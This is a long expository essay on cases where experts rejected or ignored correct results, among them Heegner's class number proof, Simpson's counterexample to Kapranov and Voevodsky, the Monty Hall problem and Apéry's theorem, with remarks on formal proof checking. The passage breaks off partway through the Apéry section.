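# When experts were shown correct results and did not recognize them

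## What counts as failing to recognize a correct result

Experts sometimes examine a correct result and judge it to be wrong, as mathematicians have done with proofs, scientists with findings, and strong chess and Go players with moves. Such an error can last for years, even past the death of the person who found the result.

In *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952), Kurt Heegner, a private scholar who never held a university post, solved a problem in number theory that goes back to a book Gauss published in 1801. Other mathematicians did not accept the proof because they believed it had a gap. Heegner died in 1965, before the proof was recognized as correct. A year later Harold Stark and Alan Baker solved the same problem. Several mathematicians went back to the 1952 paper only after that, as Patterson recounts in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, and found the proof sound. They published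 their findings between 1968 and 1970.

Historians have long collected episodes in which experts failed to recognize correct results. These episodes are now of practical interest too, because AI systems have begun to produce mathematics in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. About 45% of the papers came with code for a computer to check. For the rest, someone has to read the proof and decide whether it is correct, and the history of how experts judged other people's correct work is some guide to how well experts will do this.

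### Three conditions

A clear case of experts failing to recognize a correct result meets three conditions:

1. Someone put the result before competent judges.
2. Those judges rejected it or disputed it.
3. Its correctness later became clear, by means that the judges' successors accept.

Competent judges are the people that others in the field would turn to. In the sciences they are often referees, experts asked by a journal or society to judge a submitted work. Even the best judges available may lack a piece of knowledge needed to recognize a particular result. The number theorist Bryan Birch, one of those who re-examined Heegner's paper, writes in *Heegner Points* (2004) that by 1952 nobody was left who knew the older theory behind it well enough to appreciate the paper.

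The judges must also have objected to the correctness of the result. Editors reject many manuscripts without sending them to referees (desk rejection), often because a paper is too long or too narrow for their journal. In those cases they are not judging whether the paper is right. A *false rejection* means judging a correct result to be wrong, or refusing it for being wrong.

Without the requirement that successors agree, anyone with a loyal following could claim to be a victim of false rejection. In 1989 the electrochemist Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures. Nearly everyone who tried to repeat the experiment failed, and most of those who reported success later withdrew their reports. Hook notes in *Scientific Dissent*, an essay on how scientists treat minority views, that believers still publish on cold fusion in journals outside the mainstream. Their conviction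 doesn't make the rejection an error. The requirement also means that the rejection of a claim still in dispute cannot count as false yet.

The opposite error is *false acceptance*, judging a wrong result to be correct. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an online essay that collects mathematical mistakes, includes an example. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published what mathematicians accepted as a solution to one of David Hilbert's famous problems, about differential equations. Plemelj died in 1967 still believing in it, and in 1989 Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample. The rate of either error means little without the other, because a referee could avoid all false acceptances by rejecting every paper, or all false rejections by accepting every paper.

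### Results that nobody judged

Many stories about unrecognized genius describe neglect, in which the correct result was published but nobody judged it because hardly anyone read it.

In 1837, Pierre Wantzel, an engineering student in Paris, proved that ruler and compass cannot double a cube or trisect every angle. Both problems had been famous since ancient Greece, and the proof appeared in one of the two leading mathematics journals of the day, but mathematicians almost entirely ignored it for a hundred years. In *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?*, Lützen (2009) describes the result as "neglected rather than criticized" and reports only one reference to it in the whole nineteenth-century literature on these problems, at the end of a doctoral thesis in Danish. Lützen's main explanation is that mathematicians of the time attached little importance to proofs that something cannot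 be done. Many may also have thought the matter was already settled, since a widely read history of mathematics had said so in 1758.

Thomas Royen's case is more recent and less clear-cut. In 2014 Royen, a 67-year-old retired German statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, which experts had failed to prove for decades. The inequality can be described with two symmetrical shapes without dents, both centered on the same target, and darts that land around the center in a bell curve. The chance that one dart hits both shapes is at least the chance of hitting the first multiplied by the chance of hitting the second. *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture extended to multivariate gamma distributions* (2014) gives a short proof. Royen defined a function that equals the product of the separate chances when the quantities involved are independent, and equals the joint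 chance when their correlation is at full strength. He then showed that the function only rises in between.

Quanta Magazine's *A Long-Sought Proof, Found and Almost Lost* (2017) reports that Donald Richards, a statistician who had worked on the problem for 30 years, received Royen's paper by email and saw immediately that it was right. Other experts seemed dismissive. Bo'az Klartag, a mathematician in Israel, received three purported proofs in one email in 2015, including Royen's. He checked one, found a mistake, and put the others aside for lack of time. Royen published the proof in an obscure journal that listed him as an editor, which did not help its reception. It began to attract readers after December 2015, when Latała and Matlak's *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* restated the argument and filled in some missing details.

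The experts who dismissed Royen's claim may have come close to a false rejection, but *Quanta Magazine* doesn't report that anyone read the proof and declared it wrong. Klartag gave no verdict on Royen's paper. The one expert whose first reading the article describes saw within a moment that the proof was correct. The failure mostly came before anyone judged the proof, in getting the right person to look at it.

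Experts had a decent reason not to look at the proof. Mathematicians had repeatedly put forward false proofs of the inequality, including two posted on a public preprint server since 2010. The *base rate*, meaning the share of claimed proofs that turn out to be correct, was therefore very low. An expert who skipped the next one would nearly always have lost nothing. Skipping it is sensible for each expert individually, but if they all do it, a correct proof goes unread too.

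### Suspended judgment and fair objections

Judges can also read a result and decline to decide. Hook describes both this response and outright dispute in the reception of DNA as the genetic material. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his collaborators reported that DNA extracted from some bacteria could change the heredity of others. Microbiologists soon repeated the finding in other species. Protein chemists objected that a trace of protein in the extract might be causing the change. They held to this even though enzymes that destroy protein left the effect intact and, in later experiments, an enzyme that destroys DNA abolished it. Most geneticists, however, worked on higher organisms and had no training in biochemistry. They neither accepted nor rejected the claim, and could do little with it.

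Only the protein chemists' position counts as a false rejection. A geneticist who held no opinion because they could not tell whether the extract was pure made no mistake about DNA, even if the delay did harm.

A justified demand to fill a *gap*, a step that the proof does not justify as written, is harder to distinguish from false rejection. Some gaps can never be filled, but the one in Wantzel's proof can be filled in a few lines.

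Wantzel's main theorem is that any length constructible with ruler and compass solves a polynomial equation that does not factor into simpler ones and whose degree is a power of two. Doubling a cube leads to an equation of degree three that does not factor, so no construction exists. To prove the theorem, Wantzel turned the steps of a construction into a polynomial *P* whose degree is a power of two. He showed that any polynomial sharing one root with *P* must share all of them, and concluded that *P* does not factor. This does not follow, because *P* could be a smaller polynomial *Q* multiplied by itself *r* times. *P* would then have the same roots as *Q* but would still factor.

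The repair is short. If *P* = *Q*ʳ, the degree of *P* is *r* times the degree of *Q*. Since the degree of *P* is a power of two, the degree of *Q* must also be a power of two, and *Q* is the polynomial that the theorem needs. Julius Petersen supplied this argument in 1877. Apparently nobody pointed out the gap in Wantzel's own text until Robin Hartshorne did around 2000.

A referee in 1837 would have been right to send the paper back and ask for that step, but wrong to call the theorem false or the proof beyond saving. In practice, a referee making either judgment might have written "there is a gap here", and historians then have to work out which judgment was meant. In a second review of Heegner's 1952 paper, which a reviewing journal requested in 2011, Patterson finds some of the critics' scepticism justified and some not.

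A referee who rejects a true theorem has not necessarily made a mistake. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews of mathematical papers, reportedly said that most of the new results in those papers were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats the remark secondhand and concedes that all its evidence is anecdotal. If Boas was even roughly right, though, referees often see bad proofs of true statements, and they are right to reject them. In mathematics, then, a rejection counts as a failure to recognize a correct result only if the proof was complete or someone could have completed it without a substantially new idea.

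### How people find out who was right

Mathematicians can settle a dispute over a proof by repairing it or by writing it out in enough detail to remove the doubts. A new proof by another route establishes the theorem, but the older proof might still be wrong, so mathematicians still had to check Heegner's proof after Stark published his.

A stricter method now available is the *formal proof*, which is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013 and is both a programming language and a checker. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib, its library of already verified mathematics, as the main reason for using it, because new proofs can build on what is there. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", in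 which mathematicians rely on far more results than any of them could verify. With a formal proof, they no longer have to follow each step, but they do have to check that the statement in the code is the theorem they care about. This is a much smaller task, though not always a trivial one.

Science has no such checker. Evidence accumulates until continued doubt becomes unreasonable, and when that happens is a matter of opinion. The double helix model of 1953 persuaded many people of DNA's role in heredity because the structure suggested how a gene could copy itself, but the ecologist Barry Commoner was still expressing doubt in the 1960s.

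Because of this slow accumulation, scientists can be wrong about a claim and still have judged it sensibly on what they knew. The biologist Gunther Stent called a claim *premature* if no simple series of logical steps connects it to accepted knowledge, and he thought it proper for scientists to ignore such claims. The book *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* takes up his definition. The chemist Michael Polanyi went further and defended the rejection of his own theory of how gases stick to surfaces, which later turned out to be correct. He argued that without such discipline, cranks and bunglers would swamp the journals. Hook takes the same side against the chemist Henry Bauer, who had complained that science dismisses minority views automatically and suffers for it. Hook's examples make a good case that many individual rejections were reasonable, but they provide little evidence about the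 total harm to science, which is what worried Bauer. "False rejection" is therefore best used to mean that a verdict was wrong, without implying that the scientists who reached it were at fault.

Games offer the clearest answers, though only for some positions. For chess endings with only a few pieces left, programmers have computed *tablebases*, complete lists of positions with the true outcome of each under best play. If a grandmaster calls such a position drawn and the tablebase lists it as a win, the grandmaster is wrong. Most positions are too complicated for this, so the standard is the verdict of an *engine*, a program that plays the game and evaluates positions. Engines beat every human player, so their verdict on a move is very good evidence, but it isn't proof, and a stronger engine may revise it.

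### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The well-known cases of false rejection are a biased sample, because people retell them when the claimant won in the end. Books are rarely written about the many claims that deserved rejection. Hook lists several by eminent scientists. Linus Pauling proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA that contained an elementary error in chemistry. Peter Duesberg, a respected cancer researcher, insisted that HIV does not cause AIDS, and the South African government acted on his advice, which led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths. Someone who knew only about Heegner and Avery would conclude that experts should be far more welcoming to outsiders and dissenters, whereas someone who knew only about Duesberg would want experts to be stricter.

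The filter also excludes correct papers that were rejected and never reexamined. Heegner's paper got a second reading because Stark had solved the same problem and suspected that the older proof was sound. Without someone like Stark, a correct paper stays rejected, and historians don't know to count it. The list of famous cases therefore omits most justified rejections and an unknown number of mistaken ones, so it can't be used to calculate how often experts reject correct work.

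Individual cases are still the best source on how false rejection happens, and the causes differ between a proof, a geological theory and a chess move. To measure how often it happens, researchers need journals' records of all submissions, including rejected papers, and experiments whose organizers know in advance which proofs are correct.

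## Correct mathematics rejected for fifteen years: Heegner and Simpson

For about fifteen years after 1952, number theorists wrongly believed that Kurt Heegner had failed to solve a problem. From 1998 to 2013, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal during that time, believed that a correct refutation of one of his own theorems was wrong.

### The class number one problem

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. Among the numbers *a* + *b*√−5, with *a* and *b* whole, 6 equals 2 × 3 and also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four numbers can be factored further.

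Adding the square root of a negative number, √−*d*, to the ordinary fractions produces an *imaginary quadratic field*. Each such field has its own whole numbers, and its *class number* measures how badly unique factorization fails among them. A class number of 1 means that unique factorization holds. Mathematicians had long known nine fields with class number 1, for *d* = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. The class number one problem was to prove that there are no others.

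In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that at most one more such field exists, but their method gave no limit on how large its *d* might be, so searching could not rule it out. Harold Stark recalls in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (2007) that as a doctoral student in the 1960s he showed that a tenth *d* would need about ten million digits, but this still left infinitely many candidates.

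### Heegner's route to an equation

The whole numbers of an imaginary quadratic field form a regular grid of points in the plane of complex numbers. The modular function *j*, a favorite subject of nineteenth-century mathematics, assigns a complex number to each shape of grid, whatever the grid's size or orientation. For a grid that comes from an imaginary quadratic field, this value solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. The smallest possible degree of that equation is the class number. If the class number is 1, the degree is 1, and *j* must be an ordinary whole number. For *d* = 163 it has 18 digits:

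*j*((1 + √−163)/2) = −640320³

The value is also a perfect cube, and Birch traces the reason to Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, the standard book on the theory. Weber studied several functions related to *j* by equations, including one whose cube is *j*. He proved that, under certain conditions on *d*, these functions take values in the same small field as *j*, rather than in the larger field one would expect. For a field with class number 1, the cube root of *j* must then also be a whole number.

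Each extra function of this kind supplies another whole number, and the equations that link the functions become equations between whole numbers. A short argument about how the number 2 factors disposes of most values of *d* and leaves 1, 2 and 7 on the list. The fields that remain are those where *d* leaves remainder 3 on division by 8. Heegner showed that every such field with class number 1 yields a solution in whole numbers of

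*y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1)

This equation has exactly six solutions: (0, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 6) and (2, −6). Each corresponds to one field. For *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, let *z* = 2(*x*² + *y*) = 20. Then −4*z*(*z*³ + 4) = −640320, which is the cube root of *j* for *d* = 163. The same calculation on the other five solutions gives the values for *d* = 3, 11, 19, 43 and 67. Together with *d* = 1, 2 and 7, that makes exactly nine fields.

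*The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points* (Caeiro and Darmon, 2025) describes an extensive literature that applies the method to other curves.

### An objection to a step Heegner did not take

Stark recalls that in the early 1960s people commonly said Heegner's proof relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Weber had conjectured that one of his functions, evaluated at √−*d*, takes a value in a particular small field. Stark calls the objection "absolutely false". Heegner used the conjecture only in parts of the paper that have nothing to do with class numbers. Birch later proved the conjecture.

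Whether the proof had another gap depends on how much detail a reader expects. In the second review of *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, Patterson points out that Heegner asserted without proof that two of his functions take whole-number values where the argument needs them to. This is a gap, though Heegner seems to have regarded the step as routine. In the late 1960s Birch, Stark and the German number theorist Max Deuring each showed that an argument about fields avoids the difficulty without analyzing the functions.

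Stark put the word "gap" in quotation marks in the title of his paper, "On the 'gap' in a theorem of Heegner". *A Modular Curve of Level 9 and the Class Number One Problem* (2008) describes Stark and Deuring as patching a "supposed gap", and Birch calls Heegner's solution correct but too succinct. A referee in 1952 could fairly have asked for more detail. Instead, the critics found fault with a conjecture that the proof never used and concluded that the proof failed.

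### From "incomprehensible" to "wrong"

Heegner was 58 when the paper came out. He was living in considerable poverty and had been seriously ill about two years earlier, probably with a stroke. In 1954 Bruno Schoeneberg reviewed the paper for *Zentralblatt*, a German journal of reviews, and wrote that he could not understand the proofs in several places, though he did not call them wrong. Patterson thinks that neither Schoeneberg nor Morgan Ward, who reviewed the paper for the journal's American counterpart, made much effort to follow the argument. Sarvadaman Chowla mentioned Heegner's work only briefly at a Princeton seminar in 1957–58.

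Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963 while working on his thesis. That same year, participants at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, which Stark did not attend, reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. Stark calls this fortunate for himself, "if not for mathematics", because he could graduate in 1964 with a thesis on a problem that people still thought was open.

Alan Baker's 1966 solution used a new, very general method for estimating combinations of logarithms. Stark's solution, from the same year, started from the Kronecker limit formula, a classical result in analysis, and left no doubt that the theorem was true. Stark's paper also discussed Heegner's work, and he believes it was the first since 1952 to outline what Heegner's proof really involved.

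Birch also first read Heegner's paper in 1966, after people had told him that it was wrong. As far as he could see, it followed from results in Weber's book. He had to work through Weber to be sure, and by the end of 1967 he was. Papers by Deuring, Stark, Birch, Carl Ludwig Siegel and Curt Meyer followed over the next three years. In 1970 Chowla, who had passed over Heegner quickly in Princeton, published a two-page note titled *The Heegner-Stark-Baker-Deuring-Siegel Theorem*.

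Some accounts treat Stark's proof as a version of Heegner's, and the memoir *Alan Baker* (2020) says that it was based on Heegner's work. Stark disagrees. He writes that the two papers arrive at the same Diophantine equations, but he invites anyone to read both and then say that they give the same proof. Patterson's description supports him, since Stark's paper does not openly use modular functions and develops everything it needs from the limit formula. However, the proofs do resemble each other at a deeper level. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre observed that both amount to finding the whole-number points on the same modular curve.

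### Why nobody checked sooner

Birch puts much of the blame on the writing, which he calls "amateurish and rather mystical". The paper opens with the history of a different problem, calls a Pythagorean triangle a "Harpedonapten triangle", and then abruptly solves the class number problem. Patterson adds that the German is sophisticated and that many of the technical terms were already obsolete. Mathematicians elsewhere therefore depended on a few Germans, including Deuring and Siegel, to judge the paper, and these Germans commented on it only after 1966.

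Heegner's lack of standing probably mattered too. Birch remembers him as having a low-grade post at a school in East Berlin. Patterson, who later reconstructed Heegner's life with two colleagues, says he had no independent income after the war and had worked for a few years for *Zentralblatt*, which then printed Schoeneberg's review. On either account he was an outsider. Patterson suspects that the leading German mathematicians would have made more effort for an established figure.

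Experts were also scarce, because modular functions had been out of fashion for half a century. In 1966 Weber's *Algebra* was still the best book on their arithmetic that Birch could find. Patterson adds that the older literature contained mistakes, and that Heegner was the first to use the full strength of the theory to solve an open problem about numbers. Even a reader who followed every step would have had to ask whether the theorems taken from Weber were true. That was a good reason to withhold judgment, but not to call the proof wrong.

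The shortage of experts seems the most important of these causes, but it could have been overcome. Birch started without knowing Weber's book and without good German, and he needed less than two years. Other able number theorists could presumably have done the same in the 1950s, but they had no reason to spend that time on a difficult paper by an unknown author that everyone said was wrong. Stark's solution gave them a reason, because a claimed proof was much more likely to be sound once the theorem was known to be true. Birch also had a reason of his own, his interest in the rest of the paper.

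The rest of the paper concerns *congruent numbers*, the whole numbers that are areas of right triangles whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 6 is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and 5 is the area of the triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves remainder 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is congruent. Birch writes that this part was clearly correct, yet nobody realized that it contained the beginnings of a valuable new method. Birch developed the method into the theory of what are now called Heegner points. According to Caeiro and Darmon, these points underlie the best results on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a central problem in number theory.

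### Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem

Carlos Simpson's result is in topology, where two spaces have the same *homotopy type* if stretching, bending and shrinking can turn one into the other. Alexander Grothendieck proposed to represent homotopy types algebraically by recording a space's points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on without end. The resulting structure is called an *∞-groupoid*. "Groupoid" means that every step can be undone, as one can walk a path backwards.

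The difficulty is in joining the pieces. If every path takes one unit of time, joining three paths end to end gives the same track whichever pair is joined first, but at different speeds. The two results are unequal, although one can be deformed into the other. In a *weak* ∞-groupoid, the rules for joining hold only up to such deformations, which obey their own rules only up to further deformations, and so on. In a *strict* ∞-groupoid, the rules hold exactly, which makes calculation far easier.

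Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991), in *∞-groupoids and homotopy types*, claimed that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every homotopy type if inverses need only be approximate. Henry (2017), in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category*, explains that they started from the old trick of letting paths have different lengths. Joining a path of length 2 to one of length 3 gives a path of length 5, and when several paths are joined in a row, it no longer matters which neighboring pair is joined first. Kapranov and Voevodsky tried to extend the trick to every dimension by gluing diagrams together.

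Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic (2025) remark in *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* that if the theorem had been true, there would have been little reason to study weak groupoids.

### Simpson's counterexample

In October 1998, Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that the theorem fails for one of the simplest spaces, the 2-sphere, which is the surface of an ordinary ball. It already fails for the sphere's *3-type*, the part of its homotopy type that records information up to dimension three. A strict 3-groupoid is the matching algebraic structure, which also stops at dimension three.

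The core of the argument takes a few lines. Fix a point, and consider the constant path that never leaves it. Let *a* and *b* be two deformations that start and end at this constant path. One can perform them one after the other, written *a* ∘ *b*, or place them side by side, written *a* ∗ *b*. Let *e* be the deformation that moves nothing. Strict groupoids obey an exact *interchange law*, which says that four deformations arranged in a square give the same result whether one combines the rows first or the columns:

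(*a* ∗ *b*) ∘ (*c* ∗ *d*) = (*a* ∘ *c*) ∗ (*b* ∘ *d*)

Inserting *e* in two different ways gives two results:

*a* ∘ *b* = (*a* ∗ *e*) ∘ (*e* ∗ *b*) = (*a* ∘ *e*) ∗ (*e* ∘ *b*) = *a* ∗ *b*

*a* ∘ *b* = (*e* ∗ *a*) ∘ (*b* ∗ *e*) = (*e* ∘ *b*) ∗ (*a* ∘ *e*) = *b* ∗ *a*

So *a* ∗ *b* and *b* ∗ *a* are exactly equal in a strict groupoid. In a real space they differ, and exchanging them requires sliding the two deformations around each other. The sliding is three-dimensional information. On the 2-sphere this information is not trivial, and a strict groupoid cannot represent it.

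To turn this into a proof, Simpson supposed that some strict 3-groupoid described the 3-type of the 2-sphere. He showed that its two-dimensional and three-dimensional information would then separate completely. That would give the sphere a nonzero cohomology class in dimension three, which a two-dimensional surface cannot have.

Simpson writes that the phenomenon is "actually well-known" and cites Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins's work from 1981, among others. But the earlier results did not rule out Kapranov and Voevodsky's claim. Brown and Higgins had required exact inverses, and others had considered only the standard way of turning a groupoid into a space, whereas Kapranov and Voevodsky had built their own. Simpson ruled out the claim by proving the result for every construction with one basic property, that the groupoid and the space have the same homotopy groups (which describe the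 loops and higher-dimensional spheres in a space).

Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed in two propositions that their construction has this property. Simpson therefore concluded only that if both propositions are true, the main result is false. He could not say which step of their proof was wrong, but he suspected the treatment of identity elements such as *e*. He conjectured that their argument would prove a corrected theorem in which identities, too, hold only approximately.

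### Why Voevodsky stayed sure

In his lecture slides *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) admits that he was sure of his own theorem until the autumn of 2013. Before Simpson's paper appeared, he and Kapranov had considered a similar critique and convinced each other that it did not apply. He doesn't identify that critique, but Simpson mentions that the 1991 paper had already explained why Brown and Higgins's result did not cover its looser definition. If this was the objection Voevodsky had in mind, he was relying on an answer that Simpson had written his paper to overcome.

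Voevodsky blames two things for the delay. One is that Simpson offered a counterexample without locating the mistake, so it was unclear which of the two papers contained an error. A valid counterexample refutes a theorem even if nobody can find the flaw in its proof, but readers had two long technical arguments with incompatible conclusions. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* likewise reports that Simpson concluded one of the two papers had to be wrong.

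The other is reputation, as both Kapranov and Voevodsky were well known by 1998. Other researchers doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but Voevodsky says that "no one came forward and challenged us on it".

Kapranov and Voevodsky themselves seem to have been mainly responsible for the false rejection. Specialists had mostly accepted Simpson's result, some well before 2013. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) states flatly that Simpson had proved the looser definition insufficient, and supports the same conclusion about the 2-sphere with a different argument. The false theorem has lasted longer further from the field. A web page on *homotopy type theory* from a group of American mathematics institutes, still online in 2026, credits Kapranov and Voevodsky with proving Grothendieck's conjecture.

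Reputation counted against Heegner and in favor of Kapranov and Voevodsky, and trusting it misled people both times. The precision of an objection was not a useful guide either. Heegner's critics pointed to a specific flaw that his proof did not have, while Simpson could not identify any flaw in the proof he doubted, although it had at least one. Checking Heegner's proof meant learning a forgotten theory, but Voevodsky already knew everything he needed to check Simpson's refutation. However, as long as Voevodsky believed the false theorem that Simpson had refuted, he had to think that any refutation contained a mistake.

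### Locating the error

Mathematicians took about twenty years to find the mistake that Simpson could not point to. Henry noticed that the diagrams Kapranov and Voevodsky used are not allowed to contain loops, but that gluing two permitted diagrams can create one. The proof of Lemma 3.4 appears to assume that the glued diagram is always permitted. Henry suggested only that this might be one of the problems, and the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, an annotated list of Voevodsky's work, says that the error "probably" lies there.

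Amar Hadzihasanovic later published an account of a specific mistake in the proof of the 1991 theorem. In a discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum, he said that he had known of the mistake for some time and wrote it up only when he realized that others might be interested. According to an earlier thread there, the proof of one half of the theorem had repairable flaws, but the proof of the other half had a fatal mistake, because the construction creates deformations that were not in the original structure.

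Simpson's guess about identity elements has been partly confirmed. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture*, Henry (2018) proved one version of the corrected theorem using Kapranov and Voevodsky's original strategy, but left a more general version open. Henry had said a year earlier that if such a version held, the 1991 result was much closer to being true than people had thought. This may help explain why two strong mathematicians found it so convincing.

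### Voevodsky's turn to computer-checked proof

An error in one of his own papers first led Voevodsky to computers. He still thought Simpson's paper was wrong when he began looking for software to check proofs. His own paper, written in 1992–93, was central to his work on *motivic cohomology*, a theory that carries methods of topology over to algebraic equations. In 1999–2000 he lectured on it while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as stated, which none of the several groups that had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 had noticed. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications and published the corrected argument in 2006.

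Voevodsky writes that this scared him. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Around 2000 he looked for a practical *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and found none. Most mathematicians he spoke to thought the idea was impractical. He names Simpson as one of the very few who kept working on it.

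The failure of the 1991 theorem, once Voevodsky accepted it, strengthened the case. He had already learned from the motivic paper that a mistake can go unnoticed for years, and the dispute with Simpson showed that one can survive even a published refutation, because people may be unable to tell which side is wrong. The 1991 paper also contributed to his solution. His *univalent foundations*, a new foundation for mathematics that he first presented publicly in 2009, takes homotopy types as the basic objects and builds everything else from them. He describes this as a reversal of the idea of Grothendieck's that he and Kapranov had tried to prove.

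Voevodsky estimated that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, according to *Univalent Foundations*, an Institute for Advanced Study announcement of one of his talks. By 2014 he was doing his mathematics with a proof assistant, and wrote that he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes or about how to convince others that his arguments were correct.

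## Doubted proofs and how they were checked: Monty Hall, Apéry, de Branges, Hales and Mochizuki

About fifteen years passed before anyone read Heegner's proof carefully. Experts who doubted other correct results came to accept them within days or months, but checking one proof took about 20 years of human labor. Much of the difference came from the kind of check available.

### The Monty Hall problem

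A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the doors the contestant did not pick to show a goat, then offers a switch to the last door. Marilyn vos Savant, who answered readers' puzzles in the American magazine *Parade*, wrote that the contestant should switch. About 10,000 readers then wrote to the magazine, nearly 1,000 of them with PhDs, and most told her she was wrong, according to the Wikipedia article *Monty Hall problem*.

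Counting the cases shows that the two remaining closed doors are not equally likely to hide the car, contrary to the usual objection that each must have a chance of one half. Vazsonyi (1999), in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, recalls doing the count while driving home from a walk on the beach. Suppose the car is behind door 1.

- If the contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 2 or door 3, and switching loses.
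- If the contestant picks door 2, the host has to open door 3, and switching wins.
- If the contestant picks door 3, the host has to open door 2, and switching wins.

The objection fails because the host's choice depends on where the car is. Whenever the contestant has picked a goat, the host must leave the car's door closed, so switching wins. The three picks are equally likely and two of them are goats, so switching wins two times out of three.

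Some of the objectors had an excuse. Cut the Knot's *Monty Hall Dilemma* points out that the published puzzle mentioned the host's knowledge but never stated outright that the host always uses it to show a goat. Without that rule, the host might open one of the other two doors at random. In six such games, the contestant picks the car twice on average, and the host shows a goat both times. In the other four, the host shows the car twice and a goat twice. A goat therefore appears in four games and switching wins two of them, so "it makes no difference" is the right answer to this slightly different puzzle.

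This can't explain all the resistance, because many people still rejected the answer after seeing explanations, simulations and formal proofs. The letters also don't show what share of people with doctorates get the puzzle wrong, since readers who agreed with vos Savant had little reason to write.

Paul Erdős's reaction to the Monty Hall problem is a better test of expert judgment, because he was one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century and knew probability theory very well. When he visited Vazsonyi in 1995, Vazsonyi mentioned the problem and its answer, which is to switch doors, and expected to move on. Erdős replied, "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference." Vazsonyi drew the cases as a decision tree, but this did not convince him. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated, and demanded to know the reason for switching. Vazsonyi had no reason to give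 beyond the tree, so he ran a simulation on his computer. Switching won about two thirds of the 100,000 games.

Vazsonyi tells a shorter version of the story in *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes’ Theorem*, where he writes simply that the simulation convinced Erdős. In the 1999 version, Erdős is "reluctantly convinced" and still complains that he does not understand why. A few days later, Erdős telephoned to say that the mathematician Ron Graham had explained the reason and he now understood. Erdős passed the explanation on to Vazsonyi, who couldn't follow it.

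Both versions come from the same witness, and they agree on the order of events. Erdős accepted the answer before he knew why it was right, because of a test that gave him no insight. Vazsonyi blamed the whole controversy on mathematicians' ignorance of decision trees. That seems unlikely to explain Erdős's resistance, because the tree has only three branches and he had it in front of him. He apparently trusted his intuition more than a short calculation that contradicted it, but found the results of 100,000 games harder to dismiss.

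### Apéry's theorem

Adding the reciprocals of the cubes gives a number that mathematicians write as ζ(3):

ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + … = 1.2020569…

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found exact values for the corresponding sums with even powers, such as π²/6 for squares. All these values are irrational, so none can be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. Nobody could determine whether ζ(3) was also irrational. In June 1978 Roger Apéry, a French mathematician in his sixties who was not widely known, announced a proof that it is and lectured on it at a conference in Marseille.

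The number theorist Alfred van der Poorten attended Apéry's lecture. In *A Proof that Euler Missed* (1997), he recalls that there was general scepticism beforehand and that the lecture tended to strengthen it to "rank disbelief". To anyone who listened casually or knew little French, it sounded like "a sequence of unlikely assertions". Scientific American's *Mysterious Constant That Makes Mathematicians Despair* adds that Apéry made jokes and left out crucial explanations. Near the start, he wrote down an equation that nobody in the room knew. When asked where it came from, he reportedly answered, "They grow in my garden," and many people are said to have walked out.

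The equation was

ζ(3) = 5/2 × (1/(1³ × 2) − 1/(2³ × 6) + 1/(3³ × 20) − 1/(4³ × 70) + …)

where 2, 6, 20 and 70 are the middle numbers in every second row of Pascal's triangle. Someone in the audience had an electronic calculator, which was still unusual, and wrote a short program to test it. The two sides agreed. Six terms of the series already give 1.202055. A wrong formula would hardly come so close by accident, and Apéry had the room's attention again.

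His way of reaching the formula would have alarmed a careful listener. Batut and Mendes France (1980), in *A propos de l'irrationalité de ∑ 1/n³*, an article for French mathematics teachers, reconstruct the starting point. Apéry took an identity that holds under certain conditions and used it where the conditions fail:

1/*n*² = 1/(*n*² − 1) − 1/((*n*² − 1)(*n*² − 4)) + 4/((*n*² − 1)(*n*² − 4)(*n*² − 9)) − …

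For any whole number *n*, the *n*th term contains *n*² − *n*² in the denominator, so that term and every later one divide by zero. Batut and Mendes France call the equality "scandalous". Stopping just before the division by zero and adding a small correction makes it valid. For *n* = 2, the sum stops after 1/3, the correction is −1/12, and 1/3 − 1/12 is 1/4. Dividing the corrected identities by *n* and adding them for all *n* leads to Apéry's formula.

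The formula alone does not prove that ζ(3) is irrational. For that, Apéry needed fractions that approach ζ(3) extremely fast compared with the size of their denominators. He got them from a rule that computes each number in a sequence from the previous two:

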